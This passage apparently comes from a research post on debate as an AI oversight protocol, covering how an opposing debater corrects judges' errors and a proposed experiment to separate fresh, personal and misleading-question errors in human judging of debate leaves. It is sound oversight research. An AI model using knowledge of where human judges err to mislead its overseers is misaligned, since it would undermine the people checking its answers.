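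So far, adding an opposing debater has helped more than any of these measures. It can correct errors that voting can't, because the opponent can give judges evidence that all of them lacked. But it can't correct the errors judges still make after hearing the opponent's best argument, and those are the errors that matter at a leaf.

UK AISI also suggests experiments with people on how small changes affect the outcome of an oversight protocol. One version could separate the sources of error. Researchers would take leaves with known answers from real debates and ask the same people to judge them twice, several weeks apart, with half of the leaves reworded the second time. Changes in a person's answers to identical questions would measure the fresh part of the error, and differences between people would measure the personal part. Leaves that most people got wrong both times would be the misleading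 ones. If rewording prevented many of these errors, an honest debater could avoid them by asking a better question.
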